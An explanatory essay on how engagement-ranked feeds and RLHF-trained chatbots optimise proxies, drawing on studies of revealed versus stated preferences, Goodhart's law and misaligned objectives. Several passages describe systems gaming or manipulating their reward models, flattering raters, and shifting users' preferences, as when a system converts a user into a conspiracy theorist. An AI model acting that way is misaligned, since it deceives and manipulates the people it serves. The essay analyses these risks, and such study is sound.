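# Can an AI system that optimises engagement serve its users' stated values?

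## What does it mean for a feed or a chatbot to optimise a proxy?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show each person from a very large stock of posts, videos, songs or products, and puts them in order. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X all use recommender systems to produce their feeds. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes a reply to whatever a person types. It uses a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict how a passage continues, and then trained further to answer questions.

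Engineers build both feeds and chatbots by optimisation. They choose a formula, called the objective function, that scores every possible output, and they set up the system to produce outputs with high scores. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a blog post from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, calls the objective function "the machine translation of a human goal".

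People go to a feed to keep up with friends or find out what is happening, and to a chatbot for sound advice, but no sensor measures whether they got it. Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the goal people care about. For feeds the usual proxy is engagement, which means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares, viewing time and return visits. For chatbots it is a model's prediction of how much people would approve of a reply.

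*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as a set of user behaviours that platforms pick because they think the behaviours correlate with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. The definition does not specify how strong the correlation is or whose value it tracks.

### Why designers use a proxy

Feeds optimise proxies because a company's actual goals take too long to measure, as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A company may care about revenue, user satisfaction or civic aims, but none of these helps a program choose which post to show one person next. No one can trace a user's satisfaction months later back to a single post. A click arrives within seconds, and the platform records whether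 each post it shows gets one. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

Asking people would be more direct, but platforms do it sparingly. Stray and colleagues note that surveys reach a very small fraction of users, since people will only fill in so many, and that the cost of paying raters limits how much content they can label. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give cost as one reason for the standard method of training chatbots: example answers written by people are slow and expensive to collect, and most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

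A feed also has to score an item before the user has seen it, and a chatbot in training produces replies that no one has rated. According to the Partnership on AI post, engineers should therefore be able to estimate a proxy for hypothetical outputs as well as collect data on it. In practice, the system maximises a prediction of the proxy, such as predicted clicks rather than actual clicks. Errors can arise both in predicting clicks and in using clicks to stand in for something else.

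A phrase like "the platform maximises engagement" is ambiguous because companies use several measures of success at once. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop of platform staff and academics, sorts these measures by level. The highest level consists of company-wide targets, such as the number of daily active users. Below these are team goals that run for six to twelve months, then the results of one- or two-week experiments that inform decisions to launch features, and finally the formula that ranks posts. Only the formula is an objective function in the strict sense, while the other measures guide the people who adjust it.

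Platforms include engagement in the formula largely because it brings users back. Platforms that kept some users on a chronological feed for long periods told the workshop that those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often than users with ranked feeds, though the ranked feeds used more than engagement alone.

### How a feed ranks posts

When a user opens an app, moderation has already removed posts that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to between a few hundred and a few thousand candidates. For each candidate, a machine-learned model estimates the probability that the user will click, like, reply, share and so on. Narayanan summarises this as estimating engagement from how similar users engaged with similar posts. The estimate is based mostly on past behaviour, and demographic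 details matter mainly for new users.

The system multiplies each probability by a weight, the number that sets how much one signal counts, and adds the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

An objective of this form is a weighted sum. The platform ranks posts by their totals, highest first. Many platforms then adjust the order slightly so that one friend who posts often doesn't fill the screen.

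An invented example shows how much hangs on the weights. Two posts compete for the top of a feed. One has a friend's photographs of her new allotment; the other is a stranger's complaint that cyclists should pay road tax. The model predicts these probabilities for one user:

| Post | Like | Reply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allotment photographs | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Complaint about cyclists | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

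With weights of 1 for a like, 1 for a reply and 2 for a share, the photographs score 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.24 and the complaint scores 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.19. The photographs come first. Now an engineer raises the weight on replies from 1 to 5 and touches nothing else. The photographs score 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.32, the complaint scores 0.05 + 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.59, and the complaint takes the top place. The order flips once the reply weight passes about 1.6. (Real probabilities are much smaller. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.)

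A person changed one number, judging that a reply is worth five likes, while the user, the posts and the predictions stayed the same. Data can help to show which weights bring users back, though Cunningham and colleagues call even that a challenging statistical problem. It would not show whether the replies did anybody any good. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people reply because a post has made them angry, click to find out more about something, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. An explicit like is better evidence than a click that someone values a post.

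*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) turns this into a small model. For each behaviour, the platform's prediction breaks down into four parts:

prediction = value + bias + noise + manipulation

Value here means how the user would judge the post on reflection. Bias is the user's tendency towards that behaviour for reasons other than value. Noise comes from limited data, and manipulation is the effort the post's producer put into provoking the behaviour. Putting more weight on a signal amplifies all four.

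Real feeds are more complicated than this, often with hundreds of extra terms, but the weighted sum is still in use. Twitter published its formula in 2023, and Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the weights were stored separately from the code because engineers changed them so often. The platform, by then called X, released newer code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and X's description of the feed still gives the final score as a weighted combination of predictions about engagement.

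### How a chatbot comes to score well

A chatbot's objective is harder to define than a feed's, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces it to work in 2017 by Christiano and colleagues, who trained game-playing and robotic agents on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. OpenAI later applied the method to language in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

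Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. Then they show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgements, in which the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the rater preferred this second, longer reply. Scores out of ten would carry more information than comparisons if everyone used the scale the same way, but one person may give a seven to an answer that another would give a five. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this kind of inconsistency as the reason for using comparisons.

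Developers use people's choices between answers to train a separate reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score. They assume that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the answers' scores, r(A) and r(B).

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the choices people made as probable as possible. The scores have no absolute meaning because the formula uses only the gaps between them, so adding 100 to every score would change none of these probabilities. A high score means that raters would probably prefer this answer to some other answer, but both could be bad.

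The reward model then takes the raters' place. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Liu and colleagues call the reward model a "surrogate objective", and they warn that a chatbot under this pressure may drift towards answers that exploit its weaknesses. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty:

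objective = average reward − τ × distance from the starting model

The distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the chatbot's probabilities for different answers have changed since this stage of training began, and τ sets how heavily that change is penalised. Developers would need the penalty less if they trusted the reward model completely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the comparisons are still a proxy for what people care about.

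Developers can train commercial chatbots on several signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of them: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI says the relative weights of these signals shape the model's final behaviour. They are the chatbot's counterpart to a feed's weights on likes and replies. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in an April 2025 update, which it began to withdraw within days.

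### Selecting posts and writing answers

Feeds and chatbots both use a model to predict human reactions. Someone decides how much each reaction counts, and the system favours outputs with a high total. A feed can only choose among existing posts, although creators learn what the ranking rewards and make more of it. A chatbot composes its answers, so training can push it towards wording that raters have never compared with alternatives, where the reward model's estimates are likely to be least reliable.

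Feeds and chatbots also differ in when they use the proxy. A feed applies its objective whenever the user opens the app, so a new weight can take effect almost at once. The standard method for chatbots uses the reward model only during training, so a developer who wants to change the signals has to train the chatbot again.

Feeds and reward models also use evidence from different people in different circumstances. A feed relies mostly on what the user and others like her did while scrolling, whereas a reward model relies mostly on the choices annotators made when a developer asked them to compare responses.

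### What "what users want" can mean

Suppose that after a late shift a man watches forty minutes of clips of strangers quarrelling in car parks. His revealed preference, what an observer would infer he wants from his behaviour, is for more of these clips. When the app asks whether one of them was worth his time, he says no. That answer is a stated preference, what a person says he wants when asked about a particular item, such as a post or a reply. If a friend asked what matters to him in life, he might say looking after his family and learning Spanish. Those are his stated values, the general priorities he declares.

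Any two of these can conflict. If he is offered a Spanish grammar lesson at midnight and asked whether he wants more like it, he may well say no, whatever his values. His behaviour shouldn't always be discounted either, since a tired person may want to spend forty minutes on something undemanding. Still, *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about behaviour in aggregate: clicks and views over-represent quick emotional reactions relative to considered ones.

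By these definitions, an engagement-ranked feed optimises revealed preference. A reward model trained on comparisons optimises stated preference, though often that of annotators rather than the user. Neither system accounts for stated values unless a designer includes them.

### Better objectives and sufficient ones

Every proxy is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes the target. Stray and colleagues use the example of exams. Once test scores decide which pupils move up, teachers start teaching to the test, and the same score no longer means what it did.

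Optimising a proxy raises two questions about feeds and chatbots. The first is whether a better objective helps, for example whether a feed that ranks by survey answers or by users' declared values serves those users better than one that ranks by clicks. Experiments can settle a good part of this. The second is whether any objective could be enough, however carefully people choose the signals and weights, since a new objective could do much better than clicks and still fall well short of what people value. Experiments help here too, but the answer also depends on the mathematics of optimisation and on an old philosophical dispute about whether goods such as friendship and honesty fit on a single scale.

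## Do clicks or statements tell a system what users want?

A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks relies on inferring what people want from what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this inference can fail even on a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy.

They start with a guest at a party who eats a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking much about it. The host notices the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it. The guest empties it again, then goes home wishing he had eaten fewer. The host was attentive and meant well, but the refill made things worse. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

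Social media may resemble the chips. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stay off it. Those people did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self looks ahead and decides whether the visit is worthwhile. They assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, but a person who enjoys an unplanned evening of videos might disagree.

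The user looks at items one at a time. Four quantities determine how the session goes:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time one item takes.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next item without deciding to.

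While the reflective self still wants more, each item brings a net gain of v − W. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user gets nothing from the content and loses W with every item, but she can only leave when an item fails to hook her impulsive self. On average she overruns by p/(1 − p) items. Adding the two parts together gives the length of the session and what the user gets from it:

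items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The overrun lengthens the session and reduces its benefit. If the user expects a negative net benefit, she doesn't open the app.

In an invented case with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items and gains 1 from each. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
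|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues model how content's "moreishness", its pull on users to keep consuming, affects engagement. As moreishness rises, sessions can double in length while the user's benefit falls to zero, and then the user quits, or goes "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero benefit. Engineers tracking session length would see steady improvement until the user quit.

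The platform could instead have lengthened sessions by keeping p at 0 and raising q to 0.875. The user would again view eight items, but her net benefit would be 8 instead of 2. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by session length. Nor could a well-meaning outsider, such as the maker of a browser plug-in that reorders the feed, who would see only the same behaviour.

Moreishness can also come with enjoyment. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. The benefit now climbs from 5 to about 6.5 when p is 0.55, then falls to zero when p is just above 0.9, where the session is almost three times its original length. An engineer who maximised engagement would help the user at first, but could not tell from the session data when to stop.

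Engagement can be a misleading measure even when the user has no impulsive self. With W still at 1, five items worth 3 each give a net benefit of 10, while eight items worth 2 each give 8. A platform that maximises viewing will choose the eight items. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They show that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item.

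Kleinberg and colleagues also find that maximising engagement gives users close to the greatest possible benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. In a conference poster on the same work, they suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one.

The model assumes that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay could keep returning even though her visits leave her worse off, so the harm might be greater than the table suggests. But the model is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often engagement and benefit diverge on a real platform.

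### What Twitter users said about their timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. Each user installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected for them, and hid the tweets while recording them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed.

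Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They judged which emotions each tweet's author expressed and reported which they felt themselves. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and how it changed their view of each side. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

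The chronological list matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets under any ranking. Many earlier studies found that emotional posts got more engagement, but they could not separate the effect of the ranking from that of users' own choices.

The table shows the difference between the engagement and chronological timelines in standard deviations, which measure how much each rating varied within the chronological timeline. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

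| Rating | Engagement timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants more like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

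Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement timeline, so behaviour favoured it. But people said they liked its tweets only very slightly better overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list. Its political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

This is weak evidence that engagement ranking gives people a feed they dislike. Most of the conflict between users' behaviour and their statements was over politics, and a platform that looked only at average satisfaction across all tweets could have missed it.

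The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also had to rate every tweet, whereas someone scrolling normally would skip many. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets' politics and emotions. Using its labels gave similar results, so the participants' partisanship probably doesn't explain the differences.

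X has changed its ranking since 2023. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reuses the audit's data, so it covers the same period. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites later audits, by Corsi in 2024 and by Ye and colleagues in 2025, which found amplification of political posts and posts from low-credibility sources. Amplification describes what a platform shows people, so these results cannot update the earlier audit's finding about what people want.

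### A timeline built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to simulate a different ranking. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not. They then built her new timeline from the ten highest-scoring of roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random.

The new timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement timeline, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer attacks on Democrats and about as many on Republicans. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the timelines.

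People may therefore prefer agreeable political content on reflection as well as on impulse. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and others, which defined in-groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may endorse political loyalty when they think about it but regard favouring their own race as a lapse.

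The simulation used only about twenty tweets, and engagement ranking had chosen roughly half of them. Users might have welcomed civil posts from political opponents if the pool had included more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the out-group, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. The tilt towards agreeable views may therefore be fairly easy to correct, but someone has to decide that it needs correcting, because users' answers alone did not remove it.

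### Curating the news for somebody else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts from the same kinds of source and divided ten coins among them, giving more to the kinds of post they would like in an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues judged quality mainly by the source, using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news outlets for reliability.

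Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage more with those sources. One participant said he had once liked a post about a conspiracy theory and then received many similar posts he didn't want.

The study can't show how common this gap is. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had it, so they excluded four people who did not and ended up with only 20. They counted a gap whenever someone engaged with a low-quality post in the mock feed and then gave that kind of post one coin or none. An even split would be 1.25 coins per post, so this test could include people who were only slightly unenthusiastic about low-quality news.

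In interviews, the 20 participants chose an invented person (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and built a news feed for them. They first said which values should guide the feed, then ranked or discarded posts from a set of fifteen. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement.

The participants' rankings resembled the engagement ranking less than random rankings did, and they placed more trustworthy sources near the top. Eleven people mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as a value, and five mentioned entertainment. Participants still kept some enjoyable material. One included some light material because the invented reader would like it, but would not include people trading insults.

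Four participants produced something close to an engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, and one of them explained that a company's goal is to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know enough about American politics and news outlets to recognise one. They ended up choosing posts that grabbed attention.

The feeds people built for others were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, whereas the Twitter timeline built from people's own preferences had fewer posts from the other side. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. The set of fifteen posts was politically mixed by design, and almost a third of the participants were independents, either of which may have contributed. People may also recommend balance to others more readily than they choose it for themselves. When they curate for an invented reader, they are less tempted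 to give a flattering account of their own habits, but they are then judging what people ought to see instead of what they want themselves.

### The case for behaviour

Behaviour is still useful evidence. Platforms have enormous amounts of behavioural data, and Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that satisfaction surveys yield orders of magnitude less. Behavioural data also covers people who never answer surveys and posts that nobody has asked about.

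Watching videos for an hour also means giving up whatever else the user might have done with that time, whereas ticking a box to say she wants more documentaries commits her to nothing. If she says she loves documentaries but has abandoned every one after five minutes, a platform has good reason to doubt her.

Data on what people do can also correct suspicions about the ranking itself. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. Critics had often claimed, before those studies, that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such channels step by step. At least some of the viewers seem to have been looking for that material.

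Collecting more data on users' behaviour does not make that data a better guide to their considered preferences. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues, without new data, that users' quick reactions are easier to predict than their reflective judgements, partly because quick reactions vary less from user to user. If so, engineers who make their models better at predicting behaviour may mostly be making them better at predicting impulses.

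### The case against statements

People may answer survey questions in ways that make them look good. Anyone asked whether they want conspiracy theories in their feed can guess which answer is respectable. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using coins and not labelling any posts as divisive or unreliable. That helps, but a participant who sees the name of a well-known newspaper can still guess which choice looks better.

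Answers are sparse and sometimes hard to give. One of Kim and colleagues' participants thought that many people have no strong preferences about their feeds, and another expected preferences to change from day to day. The two who failed to recognise trustworthy outlets could say what they valued, but their choices of particular posts did not reflect it.

An answer about one post may not reveal much about a whole feed either. A person might want to see each of ten articles about an election but not want all ten in a row. Kim and colleagues' participants often thought about the feed as a whole, for example by placing CNN next to Fox News so that neither perspective dominated. A system that adds up separate ratings of posts misses this unless someone designs it to consider the mix. (Researchers have since tried ranking feeds by users' general values instead.)

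Some stated preferences are forecasts too. A Twitter user who says she wants more tweets like the one in front of her is predicting how she will react to tweets she hasn't seen. She might tire of them after three, or enjoy a subject she expected to find dull. Neither the Twitter audit nor the news study checked later whether participants were glad to get what they had asked for.

Behavioural data is plentiful but ambiguous, and users' statements are scarce, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using surveys to work out when to trust behaviour. A platform could ask people at the end of a session how worthwhile it was. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also hard to stop watching, and the platform should rely less on viewing time. If engagement and satisfaction rise together, it can rely more on behavioural data.

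A platform could also ask users how much of their time on it they regret. In the model, unwanted viewing equals the overrun, p/(1 − p), so their answers would help to estimate moreishness. Minimising regret alone would be a bad goal, however, because someone who never opens the app has no time on it to regret.

This is a sensible way to combine the two sources, and the Twitter results suggest that a platform should do it separately for different kinds of content. But the method depends on users' preferences staying the same while the platform measures them.

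### Preferences that the system can change

What people choose depends partly on what a system shows them. *Functional Misalignment* describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people listened to songs by unknown artists. When the researchers ranked the songs by previous downloads, songs that were popular early on became more visible and gained still more downloads. A few songs ended up far ahead of the rest, and a song's popularity varied widely between groups that started under identical conditions. The songs' quality, which the researchers measured in a condition without the ranking, poorly predicted their popularity.

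MusicLab altered people's choices and may have left their tastes alone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider systems that can change the tastes themselves. In the usual mathematical description of such a system, one fixed reward function scores each step, and the system maximises the total. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on θ, which stands for the person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change θ:

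total = sum over all steps of R_θ(what happens at that step)

To add up the total, a designer has to choose which version of the person, θ, to base the scores on, because different versions might give the same events very different scores.

Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob hates this content and scores it at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores it at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, ten steps of conspiracy content total −100 + (9 × 100) = 800. Once the system plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, even though at the start he would have wanted it never to show him this content.

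Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over time has roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. After his conversion, Bob's clicks would accurately reflect what he likes. A survey would not expose the problem either, since he would sincerely say that he wanted more. His clicks and statements would both indicate that he approved of what the system had done to him.

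A system that uses only the preferences Bob had at the beginning will leave him alone if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it first learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, and will try to draw him back if he later loses interest by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob for his preferences again from time to time may not help, because a conspiracy theorist may well ask to remain one.

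Serving a person's original wishes can also make them unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of becoming a poet. An AI assistant could encourage him until he becomes one, but he would then dislike the life. A system that followed his original ambition would keep pushing him to write anyway.

Relying on a person's final judgement gives the system even more freedom to change him, because his earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual method of training chatbots close to this, since raters judge an answer after reading it and may prefer one that flatters them.

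Restricting how far ahead a system plans removes some of these incentives, because slow persuasion no longer raises its score, but it creates others. A system that optimises only for the next click will choose clickbait, because its score leaves out the trust that clickbait destroys. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. Longer planning has its own risk, which Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases where a person can change once and never change back. In these cases, a system that scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person gives higher scores on average.

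They compare eight possible objectives. The most cautious requires every version of the person that the system could bring about to prefer its policy to inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction passes this test. A system that followed this rule could never persuade a reluctant pupil to enjoy mathematics if the pupil would have objected beforehand. The other objectives either leave some incentive for unwanted influence or are also very restrictive.

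Welcome and unwelcome influence can produce the same scores. A man who hates exercise, starts running because an app keeps pestering him and comes to love it could have the same scores as Bob, yet many people would think the app had done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, which would look different if the same mathematics were given another story. Someone has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate, and the person's clicks and answers cannot settle that if the system has shaped both.

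Carroll and colleagues' examples show what a system would have an incentive to do, but they do not measure how much existing feeds change people. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and others, who compared algorithmic and chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, Guess and others found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political party. This is evidence against a large, quick effect on that attitude. The experiment could not capture slower changes. It also could not capture the effects of a ranking on what creators post, because those posts reach users of both feeds.

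## Why can optimising a proxy harder make things worse?

Clicks and survey answers both carry some information about what people value, so raising either often does some good at first. Past some point, raising the proxy further can work against the goal it stands in for, which researchers call over-optimisation.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target.

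The regressional form comes from noise. Suppose a feed scores each post by predicted clicks, and the score equals the post's value to the user plus an unrelated error. The posts at the top of the ranking got there partly through value and partly through lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average result when value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

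expected value above average = score above average × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads. If the true value and the error have equal variance, a post that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. The score exaggerates the difference, but a post that scores 20 is still likely to be better than one that scores 10, so selecting harder continues to help. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest form of the problem to correct, since a designer who knows the size of the errors can discount for them.

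Extremal failures are harder to foresee. Among sessions of ten to forty minutes, people may well have enjoyed the longer ones more. A feed that maximises viewing time can produce five-hour sessions, where the relationship between viewing time and enjoyment may be quite different. Kleinberg and colleagues' example of content that is both moreish and enjoyable follows this pattern.

A platform might also notice that its most satisfied users exchange many replies with friends. If they are satisfied because they have close friends there, the replies are a by-product. Promoting posts that provoke replies will then increase replies without creating friendships. This is the causal form, in which the proxy is correlated with the goal but raising the proxy does not advance the goal.

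In the adversarial form, somebody games the proxy. For example, a publisher who learns that replies raise a post's ranking may end every article with a question meant to start an argument. Gao and colleagues apply the term to an AI system that manipulates the reward model scoring it, so a chatbot could itself be the adversary.

These failures need different remedies. More data will shrink the random errors in a click prediction, but it won't stop publishers from picking fights. It also reveals little about five-hour sessions if the platform has hardly any of them yet.

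### What happens to the goods a proxy leaves out

A proxy can measure everything it mentions perfectly and still cause harm through what it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this with five ingredients:

- The state of the world, s = (s₁, …, s_L), lists the levels of L attributes that people care about.
- Utility, U(s), measures how good the state is for people and rises with every attribute.
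- Resources limit what is possible. The limit takes the form C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so each gain uses something up.
- Each attribute i has a floor, b_i, below which it cannot go.
- The proxy rises with each of J attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the others.

An AI system changes the state step by step and eventually raises the proxy as far as the limit allows. The first theorem describes where this ends:

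if the state settles at s*, then s*_k = b_k for every attribute k that the proxy omits

Every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute k settled above its minimum. The system could lower k by a small amount ε and use the freed resources to raise some attribute j, which the proxy counts, by a small amount δ. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so the system would not have settled at the old one.

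This need not leave anyone worse off, because the floors might be comfortable. The second theorem identifies when the damage has no limit. For any level of utility u, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds exactly when the following condition does:

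the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every u

Compact here means that the set contains its boundary and does not extend to infinity. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

An invented example shows what the condition excludes. Two goods must total 10 units, so each extra unit of one takes a unit from the other. If people valued every unit equally, moving from (5, 5) to (1,000, −990) would leave them no worse off, because the total would still be 10. The set of acceptable states would then be unbounded, and the theorem wouldn't apply. With diminishing returns, the thousandth unit of one good is worth almost nothing, while each unit lost from the other still hurts, so utility falls without limit as the trade continues.

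### A recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the space on the screen. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, because well-being is extremely hard to measure, while revenue is easy.

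The points below are illustrative arithmetic and do not describe any real platform. No attribute can fall below zero. The feed starts out diverse and good for its community, as a chronological feed might be.

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

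The proxy rises at every step. Utility climbs to 20, the highest total the limit permits, and then drops below its starting level.

Utility stops rising and starts to fall at a point that depends on each attribute's sensitivity, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's term for the utility it adds per unit of resource it uses. In this example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement quality start with sensitivities of 0.25, against about 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so shifting resources towards revenue and engagement quality raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and any further shift lowers utility. A proxy made of the attributes that are currently most sensitive can therefore raise utility for a while, which is one argument for revising proxies over time.

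Utility falls only to 14.1 in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case of their second theorem, but the squares in the budget constraint rule out an unlimited loss. A negative attribute has a positive square, so it also uses up the budget. No attribute can therefore drop below −10, and the proxy peaks at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) even without the floors. The loss can be unlimited only if the attributes omitted from the proxy can fall much further and keep freeing resources as they fall.

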